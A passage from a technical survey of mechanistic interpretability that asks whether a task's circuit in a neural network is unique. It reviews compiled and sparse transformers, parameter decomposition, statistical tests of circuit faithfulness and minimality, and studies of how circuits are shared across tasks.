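The residual stream for this program has 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input, one holds the marks and one holds the running share. One MLP block computes the marks and one attention head averages them. Two more layers do nothing and are there only because attention and MLP layers must alternate.

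Each variable has its own dimensions, and only one block writes to them, so the network computes each step once unless the program repeats it. The intended circuit may well be the only one, although Miller and colleagues showed that even in these networks the correct set of edges depends on the replacement value.

Compiled transformers look very different from trained ones because most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues made them somewhat more like trained transformers by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The compressed networks dropped unnecessary features and stored the less important ones in superposition. But the compression leaves the network's structure unchanged, so components that were entirely zero stay that way.

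### Training a network to follow a chosen circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, used training to put known circuits into more realistic weights. Their benchmark contains 86 small transformers, of which 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified IOI circuit. The researchers first decide which attention heads and MLP blocks should compute each variable of the program. They then train the network to respond to swapped values as the program would. Let $A$ be the program, $M$ the network, and $N$ the components assigned to variable $V$. For base inputs $b$ and source inputs $s$, the loss is

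$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(A_{V\leftarrow V(s)}(b),\; M_{N\leftarrow N(s)}(b)\big)$$

which turns interchange intervention accuracy into a training target.

This loss never swaps anything outside the circuit, and that leaves a gap. Suppose the program computes $3x + 2$ and the network adds the outputs of three components, $3x+2$, $x$ and $-x$. Only the component that outputs $3x+2$ belongs to the circuit. Swapping its value changes the output exactly as in the program, because the other two cancel. Yet swapping either of those two alone gives a wrong answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore added a strictness loss,

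$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\; M_{O\leftarrow O(s)}(b)\big)$$

where $O$ is a component outside the circuit and $y_b$ is the right answer for $b$. Without the strictness loss, components outside the circuit often affected the output. With it, they had little effect.

Training on swaps also discourages backup copies. If other components could restore the old answer after a swap, the network would no longer follow the program and the loss would rise. Together, the two losses push each network towards a single circuit, at least when the parts are whole heads and MLP blocks. The measured effects still depend on the replacement value. When Gupta and colleagues substituted average values, only the circuit's components had an effect, but when they used zeros, some outside components did too. The strictness loss allows this because an outside component can still contribute a constant.

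### How well searches recover the known circuit

Gupta and colleagues ran five search methods on 16 of these networks. They scored each method by the area under its ROC curve, which is the chance that the method ranks a random edge in the circuit above a random edge outside it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect search scores 1.

ACDC did best overall, though its lead over EAP with integrated gradients was not statistically significant. It clearly beat Subnetwork Probing with masks on nodes ($p \approx 0.0004$), and a randomly chosen ACDC score would be higher than a randomly chosen Subnetwork Probing score about 74% of the time. Conmy and colleagues had found no clear difference between these two methods when they used circuits found by hand as the standard. Plain EAP did poorly. On one of the 16 networks, ACDC did worse than every method except plain EAP.

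These results show that some searches can find a circuit when there is only one. They provide little evidence about how many circuits an ordinary network has, because the researchers trained these networks to have one. Each network also performs a single task, while a language model uses the same weights for thousands. If a language model had ten circuits for IOI, a search with a perfect score on InterpBench might return one of them without showing that the other nine exist.

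A method's failure on these networks is also hard to interpret. Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't recover circuits in such simple models won't give faithful results in the most advanced ones. But they also suspect that plain EAP failed because training to perfect accuracy on swaps left the gradients very small. If so, its poor score may be a side effect of how they trained the networks.

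Known circuits are more useful for catching explanations that are wrong but fit the network's behaviour. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tested a popular tool, the cross-layer transcoder, on a small Boolean network with a known mechanism. A cross-layer transcoder is a separate network that imitates the MLP blocks with sparse features, each of which can write to several later layers. The transcoder reproduced the Boolean network's behaviour but replaced a multi-step calculation with a sum of one-step calculations. Only someone who already knew the mechanism could have spotted the error from the results. Shi and colleagues similarly tried out their hypothesis tests on Tracr circuits, where they knew the answer.

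### Forcing most weights to zero

Another approach lets training determine the mechanism but limits the number of connections it can use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such transformers on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in every matrix and set the others to zero. The share they kept fell gradually over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. They also kept only about a quarter of the activations at each node location. Because each neuron then has few connections, the network is less able to spread one concept over many neurons.

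Their nodes are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is a single neuron, a channel inside an attention head, or a place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each edge is a nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they trained a mask over the nodes to minimise both the task loss and the number of nodes kept. They set each removed node to its average activation over the training data. They looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. After pruning, they also rescaled and shifted the circuit's output logits, though they were unsure whether this step was justified in general.

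Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same pretraining loss. In a test of whether the circuits were necessary, removing a circuit's nodes and leaving everything else in place made performance on the tasks collapse.

Passing the necessity test is some evidence that a circuit is unique, because the model probably has no complete backup elsewhere. In the three-connection network, A alone would fail the test because B remains. A circuit could still pass despite having a backup if the backup works alone but other parts of the network interfere with it. The test also doesn't rule out alternatives that share some of the circuit's nodes. If a task needs node X together with either Y or Z, removing X and Y makes the network fail, but X and Z would have worked just as well.

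### A circuit for closing strings

The circuit for matching quotes has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP block, one neuron activates on any opening quote. Another is positive on double quotes and negative on single ones. Several layers later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The sign of that signal determines which closing quote the model predicts.

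The head's query, which determines what it attends to, is practically constant. Fixing it at one value across all the training data raised the loss by $2.6 \times 10^{-5}$ nats per token, whereas setting the head's output to zero raised it by $1.47 \times 10^{-4}$. The two neurons and the two attention channels have 41 edges in total, and this circuit uses 9 of them, so even these nodes probably have other functions.

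In another task, the model has to count how deeply a list is nested. Gao and colleagues found that it averages an open-bracket signal over all the text so far. Because this average shrinks as the text gets longer, they predicted that the model would misjudge long nested lists. Both the full model and dense models of similar ability did. Like the test that Wang and colleagues ran on passages repeating both names, this result is good evidence for the strategy but not for one particular set of nodes.

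### What sparsity costs

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Graphics processors are fast at multiplying solid blocks of numbers, but the nonzero weights in sparse models are scattered. For a fixed total number of parameters, making the weights sparser also makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger models reduce this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to make the most capable models fully interpretable.

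To learn about existing dense models, researchers trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates activations in both directions between the models. Training pushes a run that begins in one model and ends in the other to match the dense model's predictions.

When the researchers changed the quote-type signal in the sparse model from double to single and carried the change across a bridge to the dense model, the dense model's probability of predicting a single quote rose steeply. A similar change to a signal for whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model therefore seems to represent these variables in a form that edits made through the bridge can change. But the sparse model learned to imitate the dense model's activations, so its circuit may be just one way of computing what the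 dense model computes.

### Sparse connections without retraining

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an existing dense model instead. They approximate each weight matrix $W$ by a product $AB$ of two sparse matrices. Column $i$ of $A$ and row $i$ of $B$ together form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method seeks the factors that best preserve the matrix's effect on typical activations $h$:

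$$\min_{A,B}\;\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert hW - hAB\rVert^2 \quad\text{with at most } K \text{ nonzero entries in } A \text{ and } B$$

The researchers ranked the units by a gradient score and kept the top ones as a circuit. They compared their method with transcoders and other methods on tasks including IOI and Greater-Than, using replacements that predicted text about equally well before pruning. Their method generally needed fewer edges to reach a given level of sufficiency or necessity, with under 1% of the data. It worked on single matrices in models up to Qwen3.5-27B. It also worked in GPT-2 small with all 48 attention and MLP matrices replaced at once, after some fine-tuning of the nonzero values. As a control, they factorised the matrices exactly but without sparsity, and concluded that factorisation alone didn't explain the small circuits.

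The units themselves are not fully determined by the model. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$AB = (AR)(R^{-1}B)$$

so a matrix has infinitely many factorisations with the same number of units. The limit on nonzero entries excludes most of them, since a typical $R$ would fill in the zeros. But finding the best sparse factors is NP-hard, and Yan and colleagues use a heuristic. They also choose the number of units and the limit $K$. Another choice could divide the same matrix into different units, and the circuits would then differ before any search began.

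### Reading one weight at a time

If sparsity gives individual connections clear roles, we should be able to describe what a single weight does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested this in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), using a sample of nonzero MLP weights from four models. They set one weight at a time to zero, found where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model describe those places as a short Python function. One weight, for example, mattered when the current word was "import" or "from".

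To score a description, they switched the weight off everywhere and then restored it only where the description applied. The recovery is the share of the lost performance that comes back. They also restored the weight only where the description did not apply, and called the share that came back the inverse. The score is

$$\min(\text{recovery},\; 1 - \text{inverse})$$

A description passed if it scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. The second condition matters because a description that applied to all of the text would have perfect recovery without explaining anything.

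They tested two sparse models, one from Gao and colleagues and one that Jacob Drori had trained on simple stories for *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026). Their controls were Drori's dense model, which had the same type of architecture, and Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model.

| Model | Weights that pass on one new sample of text | Weights that pass reliably on ten |
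|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The gap between sparse and dense models is large, and it remained when the researchers changed the pass mark or the language model that wrote the descriptions. The exact percentages are less certain, because changing the language model moved them by up to 30 points. The descriptions also cover only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

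A weight with a clear role may still be replaceable. The test removes one weight at a time, so it can miss redundancy, as scores for single edges can. Most of the sparse models' weights didn't pass, and the test can't show whether redundancy is part of the reason.

### Is a smaller circuit the only one?

In the small Boolean networks described earlier, penalising large weights during training correlated only weakly with uniqueness. Sparsity ought to reduce redundancy, because a network with few connections can't easily perform the same computation twice.

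Gao and colleagues found some redundancy in one of their sparse models. In the circuit for nested lists, attention layers 2 and 3 both write the nesting depth to the same channel of the residual stream. One head in layer 3 does essentially the same calculation as layer 2, and another copies layer 2's result. To simplify the circuit, the researchers removed layer 3's contribution and scaled up layer 2's to compensate, so the published circuit omits the duplicate step.

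The researchers looked for the smallest circuit for each task, not for alternative circuits. They ran the pruning 256 times for each combination of model and task to tune it. Comparing the circuits from such runs would be an easy way to look for alternatives.

Drori came closer to searching for alternatives by pruning one sparse model 100 times, with different random starting masks and data orders. The task was a variant of IOI with sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The two names always had opposite genders, so a circuit could get the pronoun right either by matching the first name's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender.

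Of the 100 runs, 77 reached the target loss. Drori then tested these circuits on sentences where both names had the same gender, so that the rules disagreed. The full model chose the right pronoun 81% of the time, so it mostly followed the first name. But many of the circuits almost always chose the wrong pronoun, as they would if they followed the other rule. Repeated searches of the same sparse model therefore produced circuits that did equally well on the task but behaved in opposite ways outside it.

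The full model may not contain both mechanisms, because pruning may have created one of them. When Drori changed the task so that the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, pruning still produced a circuit with over 95% accuracy, though it needed about 30 nodes, compared with about 10 for ordinary pronouns. Some nodes also had different roles in the pruned and the full model. One reason may be normalisation, which magnifies the signal that remains after pruning. Fixing the normalisation at the full model's values made the circuits much larger, but didn't consistently make them behave more like the full model.

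Other reasons for caution are that Drori set removed nodes to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages, and that all 100 runs used the same tuned settings. The test also compared how the circuits behaved, not how many nodes they shared. Still, the test shows that sparse weights don't guarantee a unique circuit when the only criteria are small size and low task loss.

In a comment on Drori's post, a researcher who works on parameter decomposition suggested a further explanation, that a search that removes everything outside the circuit at once can choose removals whose effects cancel each other out. The researcher proposed letting an adversary decide which of the unselected nodes to remove, and requiring the circuit to work whatever the adversary chose.

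### Splitting weights by when they matter

Parameter decomposition uses this idea to divide a trained network's weights. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced a method that looks for components that add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need as few of them as possible for any one input. The method proved too slow and too sensitive to its settings. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) proposed a more practical version, and *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) extended it to a whole language model with a method called VPD.

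VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent reads from one direction of the activations, $V_c$, and writes to another, $U_c$. A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for each token, from $g_c = 0$ to $g_c = 1$. Training then multiplies the subcomponents by

$$m_c = g_c + (1 - g_c)\,r_c, \qquad 0 \le r_c \le 1$$

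and penalises any change in the model's output. An important subcomponent stays fully on, because $m_c = 1$ whatever the value of $r_c$. An unimportant one can take any strength between off and on. Some values of $r_c$ are random, and an adversary chooses others to do as much damage as it can. A further penalty keeps the number of important subcomponents low.

Ideally, every set containing the important parts should work, whichever other parts it contains. This requirement makes the test monotonic, so the uniqueness check from Hadad and colleagues' result applies. In their exclusive-or network, five minimal subsets compute the right output. But adding $v_2$ to $\{v_1\}$ makes the output wrong, so $\{v_1\}$ fails the stricter test. The only minimal set that passes is $\{v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5\}$, which is also the set of parts the full network needs.

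The stricter test removes alternatives that depend on cancellation, but not true backups. In the three-connection network, any set that contains A or B succeeds, so both still pass. VPD partly avoids this problem because it compares the model's full output rather than just success or failure. Removing B would change the score, so A and B would both count as important unless the output had levelled off.

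Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and the decomposition used about 10,000 of them. On average, 205 of these were important for any one token. Keeping only the important ones raised the model's loss from 2.71 to 2.94, which the original model had reached after about 12% of its training.

The decomposition only partly met the ideal. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after an adversary had optimised for 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160, so some combinations of supposedly unimportant parts matter a great deal. The researchers argue that a good decomposition shouldn't withstand every possible attack, because an adversary with enough freedom could break even a correct circuit by exploiting random noise.

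The number of subcomponents VPD used was more stable. It stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, counting those active at least once per million tokens, when the researchers varied the number available from half to four times the original. Transcoders, by contrast, used more features whenever they had more available. The stable count suggests that the network, rather than the researcher's settings, determines how finely VPD divides it, but it doesn't show that each run finds the same parts.

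Changing the unit can also change how many mechanisms there seem to be. In the model's second attention layer, several heads attend to recent tokens, which could look like several copies of one mechanism. VPD attributed much of this behaviour to a single pair of subcomponents that spans the heads, and removing the pair's contribution greatly reduced attention to recent tokens in all of these heads. Some redundancy remained even in these units, because two other pairs in the same layer, both involved in detecting phrases such as "it is", had largely overlapping roles.

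## Comparing a subnetwork with random ones and with those of other tasks

Nobody knows the right circuits for an ordinary language model, but researchers can still check whether a circuit does better than a random one and whether it matters more for its own task than for others. Shi and colleagues turned several such checks into formal hypothesis tests. A hypothesis test rejects an assumption, called the null hypothesis, if the data would be very unlikely were it true (here, with a probability below 5%).

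### Three strict tests

In the strict tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. A circuit passes unless the data provide enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, so a failure is more informative than a pass.

The equivalence test compares the scores of the circuit $C$ and the full model $M$ on each input. If the two are equally good, neither should come out ahead much more often than the other:

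$$H_0:\ \left|\,\Pr\big[s(C(x),y) > s(M(x),y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\right| < \epsilon$$

Shi and colleagues set $\epsilon = 0.1$, so the circuit has to score higher than the model on between 40% and 60% of inputs. The size of the differences doesn't matter, so a circuit that always scored 0.01 below the model would fail, while one with large errors in both directions could pass.

The independence test concerns the complement $\bar C$. If the circuit does all the work, the complement's score should be statistically independent of the model's:

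$$H_0:\ s(\bar C(x),y) \perp s(M(x),y)$$

This test is relevant to uniqueness because a complete backup outside the circuit would make the complement's score rise and fall with the model's. It is also stricter than requiring the complement to fail the task, because a complement that picks the wrong name every time still fails the test if it favors that name by a smaller margin on the sentences where the model does best.

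For minimality, let $\delta(e,C)$ be the average change in score from removing edge $e$ from the circuit. To decide which changes are negligible, Shi and colleagues add a random path from input to output, which gives an enlarged circuit $C'$, and then remove one of the new edges $e'$. They assume that the new edges do nothing useful. The null hypothesis for an edge of the original circuit is

$$H_0:\ \Pr\big[\delta(e,C) > \delta(e',C')\big] > 0.9$$

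so the edge has to matter more than 90% of the random ones. If the data reject this for even one edge, after a correction for testing many edges, the circuit isn't minimal. Because the test removes one edge at a time, it can still pass a circuit that is larger than necessary, like $\{v_1, v_2, v_3\}$ in the exclusive-or network described earlier.

Shi and colleagues applied the tests to six circuits. Two came from transformers compiled with Tracr. Among the other four, the induction circuit continues repeated text, such as "ley" after "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs", and the docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in Python documentation.

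| Circuit | Model | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of "x" so far | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Reversing a sequence | compiled | pass | pass | pass |
| Induction | 2 layers, attention only | fail | pass | pass |
| Docstring | 4 layers, attention only | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

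No circuit from a trained model came close to equivalence. The IOI circuit did best, outscoring the model on 24% of inputs, and the induction circuit did worst, at 3%. (The compiled circuits always tie with their models, so the test doesn't strictly apply and they count as passing.)

Some of the passes are weak. The induction dataset has only 40 sequences, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the independence test misses a real dependence. The docstring result is also uncertain, because the main results list this circuit as minimal but an appendix lists it among the failures, with fewer than half of its edges differing significantly from random ones.

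The failures on minimality were large. Shi and colleagues removed edges from each circuit, starting with those that mattered least. The Greater-Than circuit kept its faithfulness after losing about half of its edges, and the IOI circuit after losing about 20%. Each published circuit therefore contains smaller ones that are about as faithful, so faithfulness alone can't single out the published version.

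### Random circuits as a baseline

Shi and colleagues also designed less strict tests, which compare a circuit with random ones. They built each random circuit by adding random paths from input to output until it reached a chosen size. For the sufficiency test, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is more faithful than a random one less than 90% of the time. The test rejects this hypothesis if the circuit is more faithful than at least 96 of 100 random circuits.

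All four circuits from trained models beat random circuits. The IOI and Greater-Than circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. The induction and docstring circuits, which come from much smaller models, beat random circuits containing 30%.

A circuit can fail every strict test and still outperform most random circuits, because a random circuit usually lacks something essential. Suppose a task needs 50 particular edges, and a random circuit includes each edge with a probability of 90%. It contains all 50 only $0.9^{50}$ of the time, or about once in 200 tries. A discovered circuit therefore needs only to include the essential edges to outperform almost every random one, and useless extra edges don't reduce its performance much. If the model has just one mechanism for the task, a random circuit should match the discovered circuit's performance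 about as often as it contains that circuit. Shi and colleagues found that these two rates were broadly similar.

This rules out the possibility that almost any subnetwork would do, but it is only weak evidence of uniqueness. If one random circuit in a million were a good alternative, a sample of 100 would include one only about once in 10,000 experiments. Even the pass mark of 10% allows about $10^{1{,}936}$ alternatives among the 1,000-edge subsets of GPT-2 small.

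Removing circuits gave less consistent results. Removing any of the four circuits did more damage than removing a random circuit of the same size from its complement. When the random circuits could come from anywhere in the model, this no longer held for the docstring circuit. For IOI and Greater-Than, removing the circuit did more damage than removing the whole model, but only when the replacement values came from another input. One possible reason is that replacing everything leaves the model neutral between the two names, while replacing only the circuit leaves other parts that favour the wrong one. Shi and colleagues concluded that the damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

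Later studies have used easier baselines. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes circuits for the concept of animacy in four models with up to 4 billion parameters. When these circuits first reached 85% faithfulness, they were 86 to 94 points ahead of circuits made of random edges, so the random circuits scored about zero. Random edges mostly don't connect input to output, so they are easier to beat than random paths.

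Another problem with using random circuits as a control is that a search returns the best of the many subsets it tries, so its result should beat a random subset even in a network with no mechanism for the task. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes a stricter control, in which the researcher repeats the whole search on altered versions of the model, for example with random weights, partial training or shuffled labels, and checks how often the result fits as well as the original did. Conmy and colleagues' test on networks with reset weights was an early version of this. The control can show that a circuit reflects something the model learned, but several different circuits could pass it.

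### Other tasks as a baseline

A circuit could outperform every random circuit just because it contains parts the model needs for every task. Checking for this requires comparing it with circuits for other tasks.

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) treats overlap between tasks as evidence of a shared algorithm. It traces the GPT-2 medium circuits for IOI and for Colored Objects, a task in which the model reads a short list of objects and has to name the colour of one. The two circuits contain 32 attention heads between them and share 25, an overlap of 78%. By contrast, the IOI and Greater-Than circuits in GPT-2 small have essentially no heads in common.

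Merullo and colleagues then adjusted four heads so that the Colored Objects circuit would behave more like the IOI circuit. The model's accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and heads in later layers changed as expected from the IOI circuit. This intervention is better evidence for a shared algorithm than the overlap is, because it tests what the heads do. But like Wang and colleagues, they traced only attention heads and let the MLP blocks run as usual.

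In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Michael Li and Nishant Subramani included the MLP blocks in their analysis. They studied six tasks: IOI, two-digit addition, Boolean logic, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, easy science questions, and hard science questions. They used five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each task, they took 1,000 examples, scored every part of the model on each example with EAP-IG, and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ contains the parts found in at least half of the examples' circuits. They tested $S$ on 200 new examples.

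Reuse measures consistency. It is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

Suppose three examples have the circuits {A, B}, {A, C} and {A, D}. Only A appears in at least half of them, so $S$ is {A} and the reuse is 1/2.

To measure necessity, Li and Subramani compared the model's accuracy when the task's circuit was set to zero with its accuracy when a control was set to zero. The control is a random set from outside the circuit with the same numbers of attention heads and MLP blocks. To get the necessity score, they subtracted the accuracy without the circuit from the accuracy without the control, then divided the difference by the model's normal accuracy.

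For specificity, let $\Delta_{A,B}$ be the number of points by which accuracy on task $A$ falls when the experimenter removes the circuit for task $B$. The specificity gap for task $A$ is

$$\Delta_{A,A} - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_{A,B}$$

If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 59 points on average, the gap is 1 point.

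They did all of this first with whole components (heads and MLP blocks) as the parts, then with individual MLP neurons. They also repeated it with relevance patching (RelP), a method related to EAP-IG that treats some quantities, such as attention patterns, as constants when computing gradients.

| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
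| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

Whole components are thus consistent but barely specific, and neurons are the reverse. The pattern also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

High reuse doesn't show that a circuit performs the task. Component circuits for Boolean logic had high reuse, but removing them did little more damage than removing the controls. In another model, OLMo-2-1B, reuse was highest during the first 32 billion tokens of training, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance.

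### How much depends on size

A "10% circuit" means something very different for components and for neurons. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, with 9,216 neurons in each block. Its addition circuit consists of about 24 components, all of them MLP blocks. Removing this circuit switches off roughly nine-tenths of the model's MLP neurons and, unsurprisingly, harms other tasks too. The model's neuron circuits contain an average of 2,242 neurons, less than 1% of the total, because so few neurons recur.

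The small number of blocks also forces the circuits to overlap. Any two sets of 24 blocks chosen from 26 have at least 22 in common, an overlap of at least 85%. Only about two MLP blocks remain outside the addition circuit, so no control set drawn from outside it can match its size and make-up.

Size can't explain everything, because component circuits were no more specific in models with more components. Llama 3.2 3B has 700 components and Qwen3 4B has 1,188, so a 10% circuit in either model can include all the MLP blocks and many other components. The average gap in the two Llama models and Qwen still ranged from −0.6 to 2.7 points.

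Accuracy also has a floor, so if removing either of two circuits disables the model completely, the gap is zero even if the circuits contain some task-specific parts. Li and Subramani therefore split each pair of component circuits into the parts they share and the parts found in only one, and removed each group separately. For this test, they used only components that appeared in every example's circuit. Removing the shared parts did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts found in only one task's circuit generally hurt other tasks at least as much as that task. Addition was again the exception, because removing the parts unique to its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. At least one task therefore does have specific components.

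### Two methods, one task

The choice of method changed the component circuits more than the choice of task did. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, compared with 0.56 for EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks.

The removal results count against the idea that each task has two different working circuits. Removing RelP's component circuits did little more damage than removing the controls, so the two methods' component circuits weren't equally important. The two methods' neuron circuits overlapped by only 0.16, and removing either one did about the same damage. But if either had been a complete backup for the other, the model would still have been able to do the task after losing one. More likely, each method found a different part of a larger mechanism, or the damage came from the neurons the two circuits share.

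The figure of 0.56 is a useful baseline for other comparisons. Circuits for adding numbers and answering science questions can overlap by half, so the same overlap between the results of two searches for one task's circuit does not by itself show that the searches agree.

### Shared blocks or shared neurons

In Llama 3.2 3B, 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads appear in the circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads mostly attends to the marker at the start of the text, as heads often do when they contribute little on a given input. The other two attend to the tokens that matter for the task, such as digits in addition. Because only three of the model's 672 heads are this general, when two tasks share most of their heads, as IOI and Colored Objects do, the overlap is more informative than it would be for MLP blocks.

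Li and Subramani suggest two explanations for the shared blocks. The blocks may do general work that every task depends on, such as recalling facts or converting tokens into a usable form. Or the tasks may use different features that happen to be in the same block, as superposition would predict.

The neuron results suggest that different tasks use at least some separate neurons inside shared blocks. Neuron circuits for different tasks hardly overlap, except those for the two sets of science questions, so two tasks can depend on the same block through different neurons. This can happen without superposition within single neurons. If superposition were the main cause of the sharing, circuits made of features should be more specific than circuits made of neurons. Li and Subramani tested this in Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder. The average gap was about the same for both,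 at 28.3% of normal accuracy for features and 29.7% for neurons. They tested only one model, and the autoencoder's features left up to half of the variation in some layers unexplained, so superposition may still play a role.

Some of the sharing probably also comes from computation that many tasks need. The neuron circuits contain only neurons that recur across a task's examples, yet removing one task's circuit still lowered accuracy on other tasks. Gemma 2 2B lost 26% to 31% of its accuracy on addition and the multiple-choice tasks when another task's circuit was removed.

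A model may solve every example the same way even if it reuses few neurons. Removing the features that recur across IOI sentences left Gemma 2 2B's accuracy at 100%, but removing each sentence's own top features made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary with the sentence. A mechanism that copies names could well use one set of features for "Mary" and another for "John", and a fixed list of neurons or features would then miss it.

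The right unit therefore depends on the question. Whole components are too coarse to separate most of these tasks, and a fixed set of neurons covers too little of what the model does on any one example. A claim that a task has a unique subnetwork is also incomplete without the unit, because a model could use the same blocks on every example but different neurons inside them.

### Specific to a task or to a kind of task

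Neurons can be specific to a whole domain rather than a single task. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in six models that removed the neurons selected for each of 46 tasks and measured performance on the others. Removing the neurons selected for one language task reduced performance on other language tasks by 20.4%, but on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Language was the most selective domain. Without its neurons, the models made grammatical errors but mostly reasoned as before, whereas removing the neurons for physical reasoning led them to draw wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences.

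Specificity can also appear in a circuit's performance across tasks, even when overlap hardly reveals it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) compared circuits for formal tasks, which test the rules of a language, with circuits for functional tasks, which test its use for purposes such as reasoning. The overlap between the two groups was small but not zero, and gave no clear sign of a division. But when the researchers ran each circuit on other tasks, both groups did better on tasks of their own type than on tasks of the other type.

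### Earlier tests for modules

Researchers asked similar questions about image classifiers and small networks before circuit searches became common. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) grouped neurons without first choosing a task. They linked neurons that had large weights between them or whose activations rose and fell together, then divided the resulting graph into clusters. They compared each cluster's neurons in a given layer with 19 random groups of the same size from that layer.

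The clusters were more often among the most damaging groups to remove than chance would predict. But the typical cluster was sometimes less important than a random group, as in networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. A partition can therefore contain a few groups that matter a lot and many that hardly matter.

Hod and colleagues also tested whether the clusters mattered more for some classes than for others, and found that they were mostly no more class-specific than random groups of neurons. In most of the networks, though, many clusters were coherent in that a single artificial image could activate the whole cluster more strongly than it could a random group. The neurons in such a cluster seemed to respond to related visual features, which several classes may share.

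In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) searched directly for parts of a network that mattered mainly for one class, and found them. They froze a trained network and learned a mask over its individual weights, using the same relaxation that DiscoGP later adopted. When they removed the weights that only the "airplane" class needed, the network began to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Other classes lost little accuracy.

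Csordás and colleagues also tested whether a network reuses one mechanism when it has to perform the same operation twice. They trained networks to read four numbers and output two sums, $a+b$ and $c+d$, both modulo 100. The network could have used a single adder for both, but the two masks had few weights in common. When they removed every weight in the first sum's mask from a multilayer perceptron, it still got the second sum right 94% of the time, but the first only 20%. The separation was even clearer in a recurrent network, which processes its input over several steps. Its accuracy was 100% on the second sum and 2% on the first.

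So these networks had learned addition twice. Whether that counts against a unique subnetwork depends on how the task is defined. Addition in general has two subnetworks here, but neither can replace the other because they read different inputs and write to different outputs. For the narrower task of computing $a+b$, the experiment gave no evidence of a second subnetwork. Csordás and colleagues suspect that networks duplicate mechanisms because it is harder to learn to send different inputs through a shared one than to learn another copy.

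Since a mask can create a mechanism by selecting weights, they also checked whether masking had changed the computation. They applied each mask to only the early layers or only the late ones and left the rest of the network intact. If the masked half had computed something new, the intact half should have been unable to use its output. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a very large network trained on the two sums, which did much worse when they masked only its early layers. They suggest that this network had combined several pathways to the same answer, and that the mask had removed the early parts of some pathways but left the later parts.

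## Removing parts of a network and watching it compensate

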